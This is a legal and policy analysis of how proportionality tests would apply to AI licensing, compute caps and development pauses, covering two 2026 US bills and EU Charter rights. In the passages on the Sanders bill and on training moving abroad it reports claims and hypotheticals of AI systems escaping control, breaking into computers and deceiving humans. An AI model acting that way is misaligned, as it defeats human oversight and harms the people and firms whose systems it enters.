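# Proportionality tests for AI licensing, capability limits and development pauses

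## What does a proportionality test ask of an AI restriction?

Courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a restriction goes further than it should. They ask, in stages, whether the lawmaker had a legitimate aim, whether the measure contributes to that aim (suitability), whether a less restrictive measure would serve it at least as well (necessity), and whether the gain justifies the burden (balancing). Lawmakers are considering restrictions on advanced artificial intelligence that range from published safety plans to a halt in development, and in much of the world such restrictions would have to pass a proportionality test.

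A law might forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁵ operations (the calculations a computer performs) until a regulator has issued safety rules. A developer ready to start a larger training run could challenge the law in court. It could argue that outside audits of its safety practices would protect the public just as well and let it go on training, without denying that advanced AI may be dangerous.

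### The stages, applied to one case

The court begins with the aim. Preventing deaths from a model that helps someone build a weapon, or from one that its developer cannot control, would count as legitimate anywhere, while shielding established firms from new competitors would not. Few laws fail at this stage, but the wording of the aim affects much of the later analysis. Audits might serve the aim of preventing mass-casualty accidents, but if the aim is to stop training above 10²⁵ operations, only a stop can achieve it, and the developer has lost before it argues its case. The judges therefore have to keep the aim separate from the means. They also have to establish how much risk the lawmaker decided to tolerate, known as the level of protection, because they will measure every alternative against it.

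Suitability requires only that the measure contribute to its aim, not that it achieve the aim alone. Our developer could object that engineers will soon reach the same abilities with less computation, or that the training will move abroad. Either objection, if true, would show that the law contributes less, but not that it contributes nothing.

The point about audits belongs to the necessity stage, where the developer must show that audits would burden it less than a pause and protect the public at least as well. The first is easy to show. The second is much harder, because a court will not normally make the state accept a lighter measure that works less well, and audits alone are an incomplete alternative. An auditor may report that a company's safeguards are poor, but someone still needs the power to stop the training run. The developer must therefore compare the pause with a system that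 combines audits with an authority that acts on the findings and has the power to intervene.

The last step is balancing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the package would remove 90 per cent of the danger and the pause 91 per cent. The pause passes the necessity test because the package is slightly less effective. The court would still have to ask whether one more percentage point justifies halting a whole line of research, tying up the investment in it and losing the medicines or tools it might have produced.

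Nobody has the real figures. Nat Purser directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models). She told the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful. That is a concession from an advocate of audits, but it does not straightforwardly support the case for the pause. A regulator who spends the pause writing safety rules will need a way to tell whether a model meets them, and will run into the same difficulty.

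Some courts separate the stages less strictly than this. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock, the European Court of Justice stated the whole test in a few lines: a measure must be appropriate and necessary, the legislature must choose the least onerous measure when several are appropriate, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims. In practice, that court often considers necessity and balancing together, while German judges tend to consider them one at a time.

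### Where the test comes from and where it applies

The proportionality test began as a limit on the police. The Prussian General Code of 1794 told the police to take the "necessary" measures for public peace, security and order. Late in the nineteenth century, the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court read that word as a limit and struck down police measures that went further than necessary. The Swiss jurist Fritz Fleiner later summed up the rule by saying that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons, a line German lawyers still repeat.

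After the Second World War, the German Federal Constitutional Court extended the test from police orders to Acts of parliament. An early licensing case, decided in 1958, concerned a Bavarian law that let the state refuse a licence for a new pharmacy if the area already had enough. The court held that the state could protect public health by milder means, such as rules on how pharmacists run their shops.

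The test spread widely from Germany. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union bars the Union from acting, in content or form, beyond what the objectives of the Treaties require. An EU regulation that paused AI training would have to satisfy it. Under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on individual rights must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary for a general interest or for the rights of others. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg developed the test from the phrase "necessary in a democratic society" in the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not contain the word "proportionality". In property cases, the court looks for a fair balance between the owner and the community.

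World Trade Organization (WTO) law is concerned with trade, and individual rights play little part in it. A government may restrict imports to protect health when necessary. Under the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, the restriction may not limit trade more than is needed to achieve the government's chosen level of protection. United States courts use related tests under other names, and strict scrutiny is the best known and most demanding of these.

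### Restrictions adopted before the science is settled

Police law assumed that the officer could see the danger, but experts disagree about whether the worst harms from advanced AI will happen at all. A restriction adopted under that uncertainty is a precautionary measure. The standard European guidance on such measures is the European Commission's February 2000 Communication on the precautionary principle.

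The Commission wrote it with the environment and human, animal and plant health in mind. Two conditions come before any precautionary measure: someone must have identified potentially dangerous effects, and scientific evaluation must have left the risk too uncertain to determine. How much risk is acceptable is then a political decision. If politicians decide to act, the Commission expects them to meet six requirements:

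- The measure is proportionate to the chosen level of protection.
- It does not discriminate, so comparable situations get comparable treatment.
- It is consistent with measures already taken in similar circumstances.
- The authorities have examined the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- They review the measure as new scientific data arrive.
- The measure can assign responsibility for producing the evidence that is still missing.

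Both parties to our case could cite the Commission's position on proportionality. In the developer's favour, the Commission said that measures should not aim at zero risk, which hardly ever exists, and that authorities should consider less restrictive alternatives, such as tighter controls, that give an equivalent level of protection. But it also accepted that an incomplete risk assessment can leave authorities with few options, and that a total ban, though sometimes disproportionate, is sometimes the only possible response.

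Under the consistency requirement, a legislature that halts AI training because a model might help someone make a virus must explain why it leaves comparable laboratory work alone. The review requirement means that a pause must be reexamined as the evidence changes, though whether it also needs an end date is a separate question. The requirement to assign responsibility for evidence fits AI rather well, since developers hold most of the information about their own models.

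The Communication is guidance and does not bind national parliaments, let alone Congress. Applying it to AI is an analogy, but a fair one, because AI policy also involves a serious possible harm, disputed evidence, and a decision that must be made before the dispute ends.

### The measures, from disclosure to a pause

"AI regulation" covers measures that work in different ways. Disclosure rules, such as California's SB 53, make developers publish information. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and it also requires incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. An audit checks whether a company follows its procedures, while an evaluation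 tests what a model can do or tends to do. A company may follow its procedures and still produce a model with an ability that nobody looked for.

A deployment restriction limits who may use a finished model, or for what, but does not restrict development. For example, a rule might allow only vetted security firms to use a model's hacking abilities. Under licensing, nobody may train or release a model until an authority has approved it. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a related measure that would license the companies themselves. According to Broadband Breakfast, AI companies would need federal charters, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would undergo testing in isolated government facilities before release.

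Capability limits forbid systems with specified abilities, or training that uses more than a specified amount of computation. A development pause stops training or modification until a set date or until a condition is met. Some lawmakers prefer a power that the government would use only when needed. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

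The burden of a restriction depends on its terms, how long it lasts and who bears it, so a court has to examine the specific measure rather than assume that disclosure is the lightest on this list and a pause the heaviest. A three-month pause may burden a developer less than a licensing system in which the authority never decides on applications. A permanent capability limit can end a line of research, while a deployment restriction may barely affect the developer but heavily burden hospitals or small firms that wanted to use the model. An audit that a giant company can easily afford may be too expensive for a newcomer.

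### Two bills before Congress

Two bills from 2026 combine these measures in very different ways. Both are specific enough to try the tests on, although no European court would review an Act of Congress.

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 a day later, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The bill combines a permanent ban, a pause and a licensing system under a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. In a proportionality test, the bill's aim comes from the reasons Sanders gave in the announcement *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. He said that the companies admit they do not fully understand their technology, that their systems have escaped control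 and broken into other firms' computers, and that the companies have not kept earlier promises to stop in such a case.

The ban's scope changed during September. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that point. The wording was narrower by the day the bill was introduced. The accompanying release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, and The Standard describes the introduced House bill in much the same terms. Both versions also count systems able to disempower humanity as superintelligence.

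The change matters because a system that matches people at a broad range of tasks is much closer to products already on sale than one that outperforms them in most fields. The burden of a permanent ban grows with every existing or planned product it covers, so anyone who assesses the bill from the early summary will overstate that burden.

The ban also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. These are capability limits in the strict sense. After the pause, firms would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that they would need authorization to develop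 or distribute a covered model.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks and must report serious safety incidents. "Large" developers, with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo a yearly audit of whether they do. "Very large" developers, for which these thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, must retain an independent verification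 organisation. The government licenses these verifiers but not the models.

Under the bill, the verifier has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Lawmakers seldom define an acceptable level of protection so openly. This one already includes a balancing test, and it tolerates more risk than a permanent ban on a class of systems does.

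The FRONTIER Act also allows a pause, for one developer at a time and based on evidence about its model. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The bills differ more fundamentally in their starting positions.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act |
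|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10²⁵ operations or more; the head of the new department adjusts the figure yearly | More than 10²⁶ operations; the Under Secretary for AI Security may raise the figure |
| Starting position | Nobody may train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, during the pause | Developers may train and release, subject to their duties |
| What ends a stop | The department is fully staffed and has issued the required safety rules | Expiry after 45 days (provisional order) or 90 days (final order, renewable on a fresh finding), or earlier if the risk passes |
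| Heaviest penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; a 10-year ban from the industry | Up to $10 million per violation per day for breach of an emergency order; criminal liability for wilful breach |
| Account | The Standard | Office of Rep. Trahan |

The ban bill reaches many more models because its threshold is ten times lower. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, but it imposes a much lighter burden than a ban, requiring developers to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report incidents.

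#### Where the bills stand

The ban bill is with the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). No committee vote on either bill was known as of early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act may also change. As introduced, it would bar states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep stronger state laws and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. A week later she had not published the bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

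President Trump's administration has taken the opposite approach to the ban bill. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rejects regulation that it calls overly burdensome and rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, though it includes measures on national security risks. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* probably refers to the same order when it mentions, without a number, one that Trump signed in June to set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot stop Congress from enacting a licensing law. It also doesn't settle the necessity question, because the President's view that licensing is too burdensome doesn't show a court whether voluntary sharing would protect the public as well as licensing would.

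Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original backer of the ban bill, wants a pause at the top of the agenda from the first day. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

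## Whose rights would AI licensing or a pause restrict?

A developer that challenges a pause in a European court has to name the right the pause restricts. The choice matters because judges give lawmakers more discretion under some rights than others. A pause also affects researchers who can no longer adapt a model and hospitals that wanted to buy one, and they may have a stronger claim than the developer.

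The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects five freedoms that AI licensing or a pause could restrict. It always binds the EU's own legislation, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in Case C-66/18, *Commission v Hungary* (2020), that a state is also implementing EU law when it restricts one of the economic freedoms in the EU Treaties and defends the restriction as serving the public interest. The Charter would therefore probably apply if Germany alone paused AI training and the pause kept a French company from offering its services there.

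The European Convention on Human Rights also applies. It protects expression (Article 10) and property (Article 1 of its first Protocol), but contains no general right to run a business.

No European court is known to have ruled on an AI training pause, so the last column below is an estimate.

| Charter right | Who would rely on it | Measure that affects it most | How severely |
|---|---|---|---|
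| Business (Article 16) | Developers, and firms that build on their models | Pause or capability limit | Heavily if the company only trains frontier models; moderately if it has other products |
| Property (Article 17) | Owners of models and trade secrets | Order to delete a model | Very heavily; licensing that requires disclosure weighs much less if the regulator keeps the secrets |
| Science (Article 13) | Universities, individual researchers, arguably company laboratories | Ban on modifying existing models | Heavily for people who study frontier models; hardly at all for most other scientists |
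| Expression and information (Article 11) | Users, and anyone who publishes a model | Deployment restriction | Lightly while similar models remain available |
| Occupation (Article 15) | Engineers and researchers | Ban on working in the industry | Very heavily for the person banned |

### Freedom to conduct a business

A company would most obviously rely on Article 16, but that is probably a weak basis for a challenge. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013). Sky had bought the exclusive right to broadcast Europa League football matches in Austria. EU law required it to let other broadcasters use short extracts in their news programmes, and to charge them no more than the extra cost of giving access to its signal, which was zero. The public broadcaster, ORF, had previously agreed to pay Sky €700 a minute.

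The Court accepted that the rule interfered with Sky's freedom to choose its customers and set its prices, but held that authorities may subject business to "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest, partly because Article 16 recognises this freedom only in accordance with EU law and national laws and practices. The Court rejected the lighter measure of letting Sky charge more because a higher price could deter some broadcasters from asking for access, though it did not point to any broadcaster that had stayed away. A legislature that prefers licensing to audits could similarly argue that audits could miss something.

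The case is less helpful to a legislature that wants a pause. Sky could still broadcast every match and sell its rights, and it lost only the fee for extracts of up to 90 seconds. A company barred from training its next model would lose much more. The Court also upheld the rule only after a review that a note on the judgment, *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information* (2014), describes as very thorough.

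Neves (2023), in *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, argues that Article 16 is not a lesser right and that AI companies hold it like anyone else. She accepts that the risks of AI can justify restrictions, but not that urgency alone can. That seems right, since a legislature that wants to act quickly should be able to say what might happen if it waits.

A company might do better under a national constitution than under the Charter. The Austrian tribunal that referred the Sky case to the Court of Justice noted that the German and Austrian constitutional courts had both found free access for short news reports disproportionate, but the Court of Justice upheld much the same rule. A developer could use this difference to challenge a national pause, but could hardly use it against an EU regulation, which national courts generally leave to review under the Charter.

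### Model weights and trade secrets

Article 17 gives owners more protection. A state that deprives someone of property must pay fair compensation, and it may regulate the use of property only as far as the general interest requires. But a developer must first show that it has property, which Sky failed to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that Article 17 covers rights that have an asset value and give their holder an established legal position, but not mere commercial opportunities. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves, can be worth a great deal, and EU law protects them as trade secrets if the owner keeps them confidential. A model that a company still hopes to train is only a commercial opportunity. A pause on new training runs therefore takes no property, while a ban on modifying or releasing a finished model regulates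 the use of property. An order to delete the weights would be the clearest deprivation and would probably lead to a dispute over compensation.

The date of training also matters. Sky signed its contract in August 2009, 20 months after the rule on news extracts entered into force at EU level, and the Court held that a contract could not give Sky a legal position contrary to that rule. By the same reasoning, a developer that trains a model after a licensing law takes effect does not acquire a right to release it without a licence.

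Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Events of high interest exclusive broadcasting rights and freedom of information* (2013) criticised this part of the judgment as a "logical inversion". Sky had questioned whether the limit on its property was lawful, and the Court treated the existence of the limit as proof that Sky had no property. The criticism is a good one, because the Court's reasoning would let a legislature avoid Article 17 by legislating early. AI developers have reason to worry, since most of the models a licensing law would cover do not exist yet. They would still have their Article 16 rights, as Sky did.

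### Freedom of research

Article 13 guarantees free scientific research and academic freedom. The Court of Justice first dealt with it at any length in *Commission v Hungary*, which Verfassungsblog (2020) called the first major ruling by a European court on the institutional side of academic freedom. The case concerned a 2017 change to Hungary's higher education law. Under the new rules, a university from outside the European Economic Area could award degrees in Hungary only if its home government had agreed to a treaty with Hungary, and all foreign universities had to teach in their home countries. The change led to the expulsion of Central European University.

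The Court of Justice of the European Union found that Hungary's conditions for foreign universities limited academic freedom, even though Hungary had not forbidden anyone to study or publish anything. The conditions could deprive universities of the autonomous organisation they need for research and teaching. By analogy, a pause might limit research by denying scientists the models they work on, even if they could still write whatever they liked. The analogy is imperfect because the Court was concerned with a university's ability to operate and did not recognise a right to any particular equipment.

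The judgment is of little help to a researcher beyond that point. Hungary lost because its measures did not meet any accepted objective of general interest, so the Court never had to weigh a good reason against the harm to research. A court reviewing a pause on AI training meant to prevent mass deaths would have to do that weighing, because the legislature would have a good reason.

Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, declares research free and does not expressly allow parliament to limit it, whereas Article 12 expressly allows parliament to regulate how people practise an occupation. The courts accept limits on research only when a statute protects something else that the constitution protects, such as life or health. The Federal Constitutional Court reviewed Germany's genetic engineering law on that basis in 2010. The aim of a pause is therefore unusually important in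 Germany. Parliament could defend a pause meant to prevent someone from engineering a virus, but it would struggle to defend one meant to give schools time to adapt to chatbots.

#### Is commercial training science at all?

The state could object that Article 13 does not cover a company that trains a model to sell it. Kovács (2024), in *Academic freedom in Europe*, calls an institution academic if it aims to produce new scientific knowledge that is open to criticism and conforms to academic standards. A company that publishes neither its weights nor its training methods hardly fits that description. If the objection succeeds, the company has to rely on Article 16 instead, which gives lawmakers much more discretion.

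The company can reasonably reply that Kovács applies her definition to academic freedom, which she treats as the professional freedom of people who do scientific work, while the right to pursue knowledge belongs to everyone. Much of the work has also moved out of universities. Private institutions now fund and host most research, according to *Look before you leap* (2023), an article on what states must do to prevent harm from science. An activity can also be both business and science. The Court found that Hungary's conditions limited both academic freedom and the freedom to conduct a business.

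It would make sense to look at the specific work the pause stops. Training a slightly larger chatbot for sale is mostly business, but experiments on how models learn to deceive people are research, even when a company runs them.

A university group probably has the strongest claim under Article 13. Few universities can afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but many can afford to fine-tune an existing model, or train it a little further for a particular purpose. If a European legislature copied the ban on fine-tuning in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, it would stop academic work that is clearly more than a business activity. The legislature could exempt supervised research, but the exemption would need conditions because fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards.

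### Users and employees

Article 11 of the Charter protects the freedom to receive and impart information. Users could argue that a model is a source of information, and researchers who publish a model's weights could argue that they are imparting information. A training pause hardly affects either group, because existing models stay on the market, but a deployment restriction affects both more directly.

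The way a government enforces a deployment restriction could be harder to defend in court than the restriction itself. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an EU directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The Court thought that such records might affect how people used their phones, and therefore how freely they expressed themselves, but it based its decision on privacy and data protection.

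The part of the Court of Justice's judgment that matters most for AI, which the English High Court quoted in *Davis & Ors v SSHD*, concerns how closely judges should review a legislature's decisions. A legislature's discretion depends on the subject area, the right at stake, the seriousness of the interference and its aim. The Court of Justice held that its review "should be strict" because data protection is important and the interference was extensive and serious.

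A law that let companies release powerful models only if they stored every user's questions for the police would invite the same strict review, on well-established grounds. A pause requires no surveillance of users, so a deployment restriction that looks lighter than a pause may be harder to defend in court.

A researcher's claim to strict review under Article 13 is less certain. The argument for it is good, because the four factors are general and a ban that ends someone's research is a serious interference. But the object pursued is also a factor, and a legislature trying to prevent mass deaths could ask for more discretion for that reason.

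Article 15 protects the right to work in a freely chosen occupation. Most engineers could keep their occupation during a pause by working on smaller models, evaluations or security. A personal ban, such as the ten-year exclusion in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would restrict this right more severely, and a court would ask whether the person's conduct justified it.

In Germany, Article 12 of the Basic Law protects both workers and companies. In its 1958 pharmacy judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court set a stricter test for rules that keep people out of an occupation than for rules on how they practise it. The test was strictest when newcomers could do nothing to qualify. The state then had to show a demonstrable or highly probable serious danger to an especially important public interest. A licence that any careful company can obtain is therefore much easier to defend than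 a pause, which keeps out new AI companies however careful they are.

### The essence of a right

Article 52(1) of the Charter requires any limit on a right to leave the essence of that right intact, a rule separate from proportionality. *Making the essence of fundamental rights real*, an article on the Court of Justice's 2015 *Schrems* judgment, describes the essence as a core that lawmakers may not violate under any circumstances. A court does not weigh benefits against this core, so a law that destroys it is unlawful however many lives the law might save. Judges understandably hesitate to find that a law has gone that far.

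When courts decide whether a measure leaves the core of a right intact, they tend to look at what the right's holder can still do. In *Sky Österreich*, the Court of Justice of the European Union found the core of Article 16 intact because the rule did not stop holders of exclusive rights from carrying on their business as such. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the essence of privacy survived because companies did not record the content of communications, according to Nexus Security's *The CJEU ruling on data retention*. A duty to store users' questions to a chatbot would cover content, so it would come closer to violating that essence than the duty to store phone records did.

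A temporary pause would leave most developers able to sell their existing models and train smaller ones. The hardest case is a start-up with no revenue whose only product is a model above the threshold. A year's pause could bankrupt it, but it would probably still lose a legal challenge. When the Court in *Sky Österreich* considered the essence of the freedom to conduct a business, it looked at holders of exclusive rights in general and did not examine Sky's own situation. A ban on a pesticide can ruin a company that makes nothing else, and if the essence of the freedom included the survival of every business, it would prevent much ordinary regulation. The start-up would have a stronger case if the pause were indefinite.

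A permanent capability ban is more troubling for science than for business, because it can end research on a whole subject. Yet Article 3 of the Charter permanently prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, and Kovács mentions cloning as an example of a legitimate ethical limit on academic freedom. Scientific freedom is evidently compatible with a permanent ban on making a particular thing.

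Whether a capability ban destroys the essence of a right depends largely on how broad it is. The "precursor characteristics" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act include the capacity to deceive humans. If a regulator read that literally, scientists who study deception could not build the models they need. If it also stopped them from publishing what they already knew, they would have little freedom left in that field. A less restrictive ban is much more likely to fail the necessity or balancing stage than to destroy the essence of a right.

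### The state's duty to protect

The people a dangerous model might kill also have a right to life, protected by Article 2 of both the Charter and the Convention. The Convention requires states to take some precautions against dangers created by private parties. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane had exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation and held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing, operation and supervision. If advanced AI is a dangerous activity in this sense, a state without any rules for it could be in breach of the Convention. But the Court also let states choose how to meet this duty and refused to impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them.

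It is more doubtful whether the duty could ever require a halt to research. *Look before you leap* finds a duty to prevent harm in the right to enjoy the benefits of science, which is part of the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. The paper cautiously suggests that a state may be required, not just allowed, to limit dangerous research that it knows or ought to know about. Under the standard of due diligence, the state must do what it reasonably can, given how foreseeable and severe the harm is and how much control it has, but it does not have to prevent all harm.

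In General Comment No. 25 (2020), the UN committee that monitors the covenant accepted that precaution applies more broadly to the use of scientific results, but said that limits on research itself must meet the covenant's conditions. Such limits must have a basis in law, be compatible with the nature of the right and serve only the general welfare. The distinction between research and its uses is old. When governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s, the Soviet Union wanted it to state that science must serve progress, democracy and peace. Most delegates refused because they thought this would give states an excuse to interfere in science.

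AI training does not fit neatly on either side of that line, because a training run is an experiment that also makes the product. If Sanders is right that AI systems have already escaped control, harm can also begin before anyone releases a model. That weakens the argument that a state should regulate only the results of training.

A citizen who sued for a pause would still find it hard to win. In 2010, the German Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted Germany to act against experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She feared that they would create black holes and destroy the Earth. The court held that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from explaining how the experiments could cause it. Someone who sued over AI could offer a better explanation and more expert support, but German courts find a breach of the duty to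 protect only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short of what protection requires. A court probably could not force a government that had introduced licensing to choose a pause instead.

Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, wants the EU to rely more on precaution. She argues that the state sometimes needs it to protect fundamental rights from AI, even if innovation slows. Her example, a halt to deepfake tools on platforms that children use, restricts only deployment. A duty to halt the training of all frontier models would go much further.

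The duty to protect is much more useful to a legislature that has to defend a pause it has already chosen. In *Sky Österreich*, the Court of Justice saw a conflict between a company's freedom and the public's right to information, and looked for a fair balance. A legislature that acts to protect life can ask for the same balancing. In Germany, it can also cite the constitutional protection of life as its authority to limit research.

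## When is an AI restriction suitable for its aim?

A legislature that cites the protection of life has to show that its measure would protect someone. At the suitability stage, a partial contribution to the aim is enough, and courts do not require proof that the measure will work. A pause on AI training is unlikely to fail this test unless the legislature has chosen an aim that a national law can hardly affect.

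German judges apply an especially lenient test of suitability. In April 2021, the German parliament restricted private meetings and imposed night-time curfews wherever coronavirus infections passed a set rate. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, upheld both measures. It held that a law is suitable if it could possibly achieve its aim, even without clear empirical evidence. Researchers knew little about how well each restriction worked, but they agreed that the virus needs contact between people to spread, so the court accepted that fewer contacts would help. Experts agree much less about the dangers of AI, but a pause clearly stops the companies it covers from training larger models in the country that imposes it.

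The court judges a forecast by what the legislature could know when it passed the law, so a forecast that later turns out wrong does not make the law unsuitable from the start. But the law can become unconstitutional later if its assumptions stop holding. The longer it stays in force, the less the legislature may rely on an uncertain forecast that it could have improved. During the pandemic, the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, kept updating the data. A parliament that paused AI training would be wise to give an agency the same job.

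The EU courts ask whether a measure is "appropriate" for attaining its aim. Where the legislature has wide discretion, they strike a measure down at this stage only if it is manifestly inappropriate. In *Fedesa*, the challengers argued that the hormone ban was unenforceable and would create a black market. The Court of Justice upheld the ban because the authorities had other means of control and a partial ban might also have led to a black market. EU judges can be stricter with national laws that restrict trade between member states, and these laws must also pursue their aim consistently.

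WTO law requires more than a possibility that a restriction will help achieve its aim. In 2007, the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, looked for a "material contribution" to the aim when it reviewed Brazil's import ban on retreaded tyres. The size of the contribution matters because the panel weighed it against the harm to trade, according to a case summary by the UN legal database InforMEA. A country that paused its own AI training and kept foreign models off its market might have to meet this standard.

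### One aim throughout

Suppose a country stops all training above 10²⁵ operations to reduce accidents in laboratories on its territory. The pause serves that aim from the first day, and would do so even if every laboratory moved abroad, because the risk of an accident would move too. If the country instead wants to prevent anyone in the world from building a superintelligence, the same pause may achieve very little, because the result depends on what other countries do.

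A legislature may state the broader aim of preventing superintelligence to show that a pause is necessary, since domestic audits cannot stop a foreign government from building a superintelligence. But that aim weakens the case for suitability, because a domestic pause cannot stop that government either. Judges should hold the legislature to the same aim at both stages. Otherwise, it could defend the pause as suitable for preventing accidents and then as necessary for preventing superintelligence.

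### Development moves abroad

A developer could argue that a national pause only changes where the dangerous work happens, because companies might relocate or foreign competitors might carry on. Estimates of how much work would move are mostly guesswork. Researchers and money can move abroad faster than large data centres, and a pause would keep more of its effect in a country that hosts most of the leading companies than in a country that hosts one.

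If a pause sent half the planned training runs abroad and prevented the other half, it would still reduce the number of dangerous experiments, which is enough to make it suitable. The developer has a better argument if it can show that the pause makes things worse, for example because the work would move to a country with no safety rules. A system that escaped from a foreign laboratory could still break into computers at home. But the developer would have to show that this outcome was so likely when the law passed that no reasonable legislature could have expected a benefit, and it is hard to see where it would find the evidence.

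### Open-weight models catch up

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The lag varies by ability, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026).

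These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A gap measured at four months would then be nearly eight months.

The lag is a serious problem for a deployment restriction. If the law allows only vetted security firms to use a model's hacking abilities, anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities six months later, and no authority can recall the copies. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had already turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

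It is less clear how much the lag undermines a training pause. Open-weight developers would soon match the abilities that existed when the pause began, but the pause would not remove those abilities anyway. It would fail only if these developers went further, which may be difficult with no one ahead of them. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that developers can train smaller models on data from more capable ones, and that they learn what is possible when another company succeeds. Epoch AI measured the lag while the leading companies were still advancing, so a court could not infer from it how fast the others would move if the leaders stopped.

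### Better algorithms need less computation

A cap on computation is weak in one respect because it limits the number of operations rather than the abilities that make a model dangerous, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same abilities with fewer operations. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a very large amount of computation as an initial way to identify the models that need regulating, but already warned that developers could reach the same performance with better data and algorithms.

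Nobody knows exactly how fast the computation needed for a given ability falls. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that it fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, but looked only at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included the effect of later training stages. For each level on an index of test scores, it drew a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least computation. It estimated that the computation needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it combined the lines.

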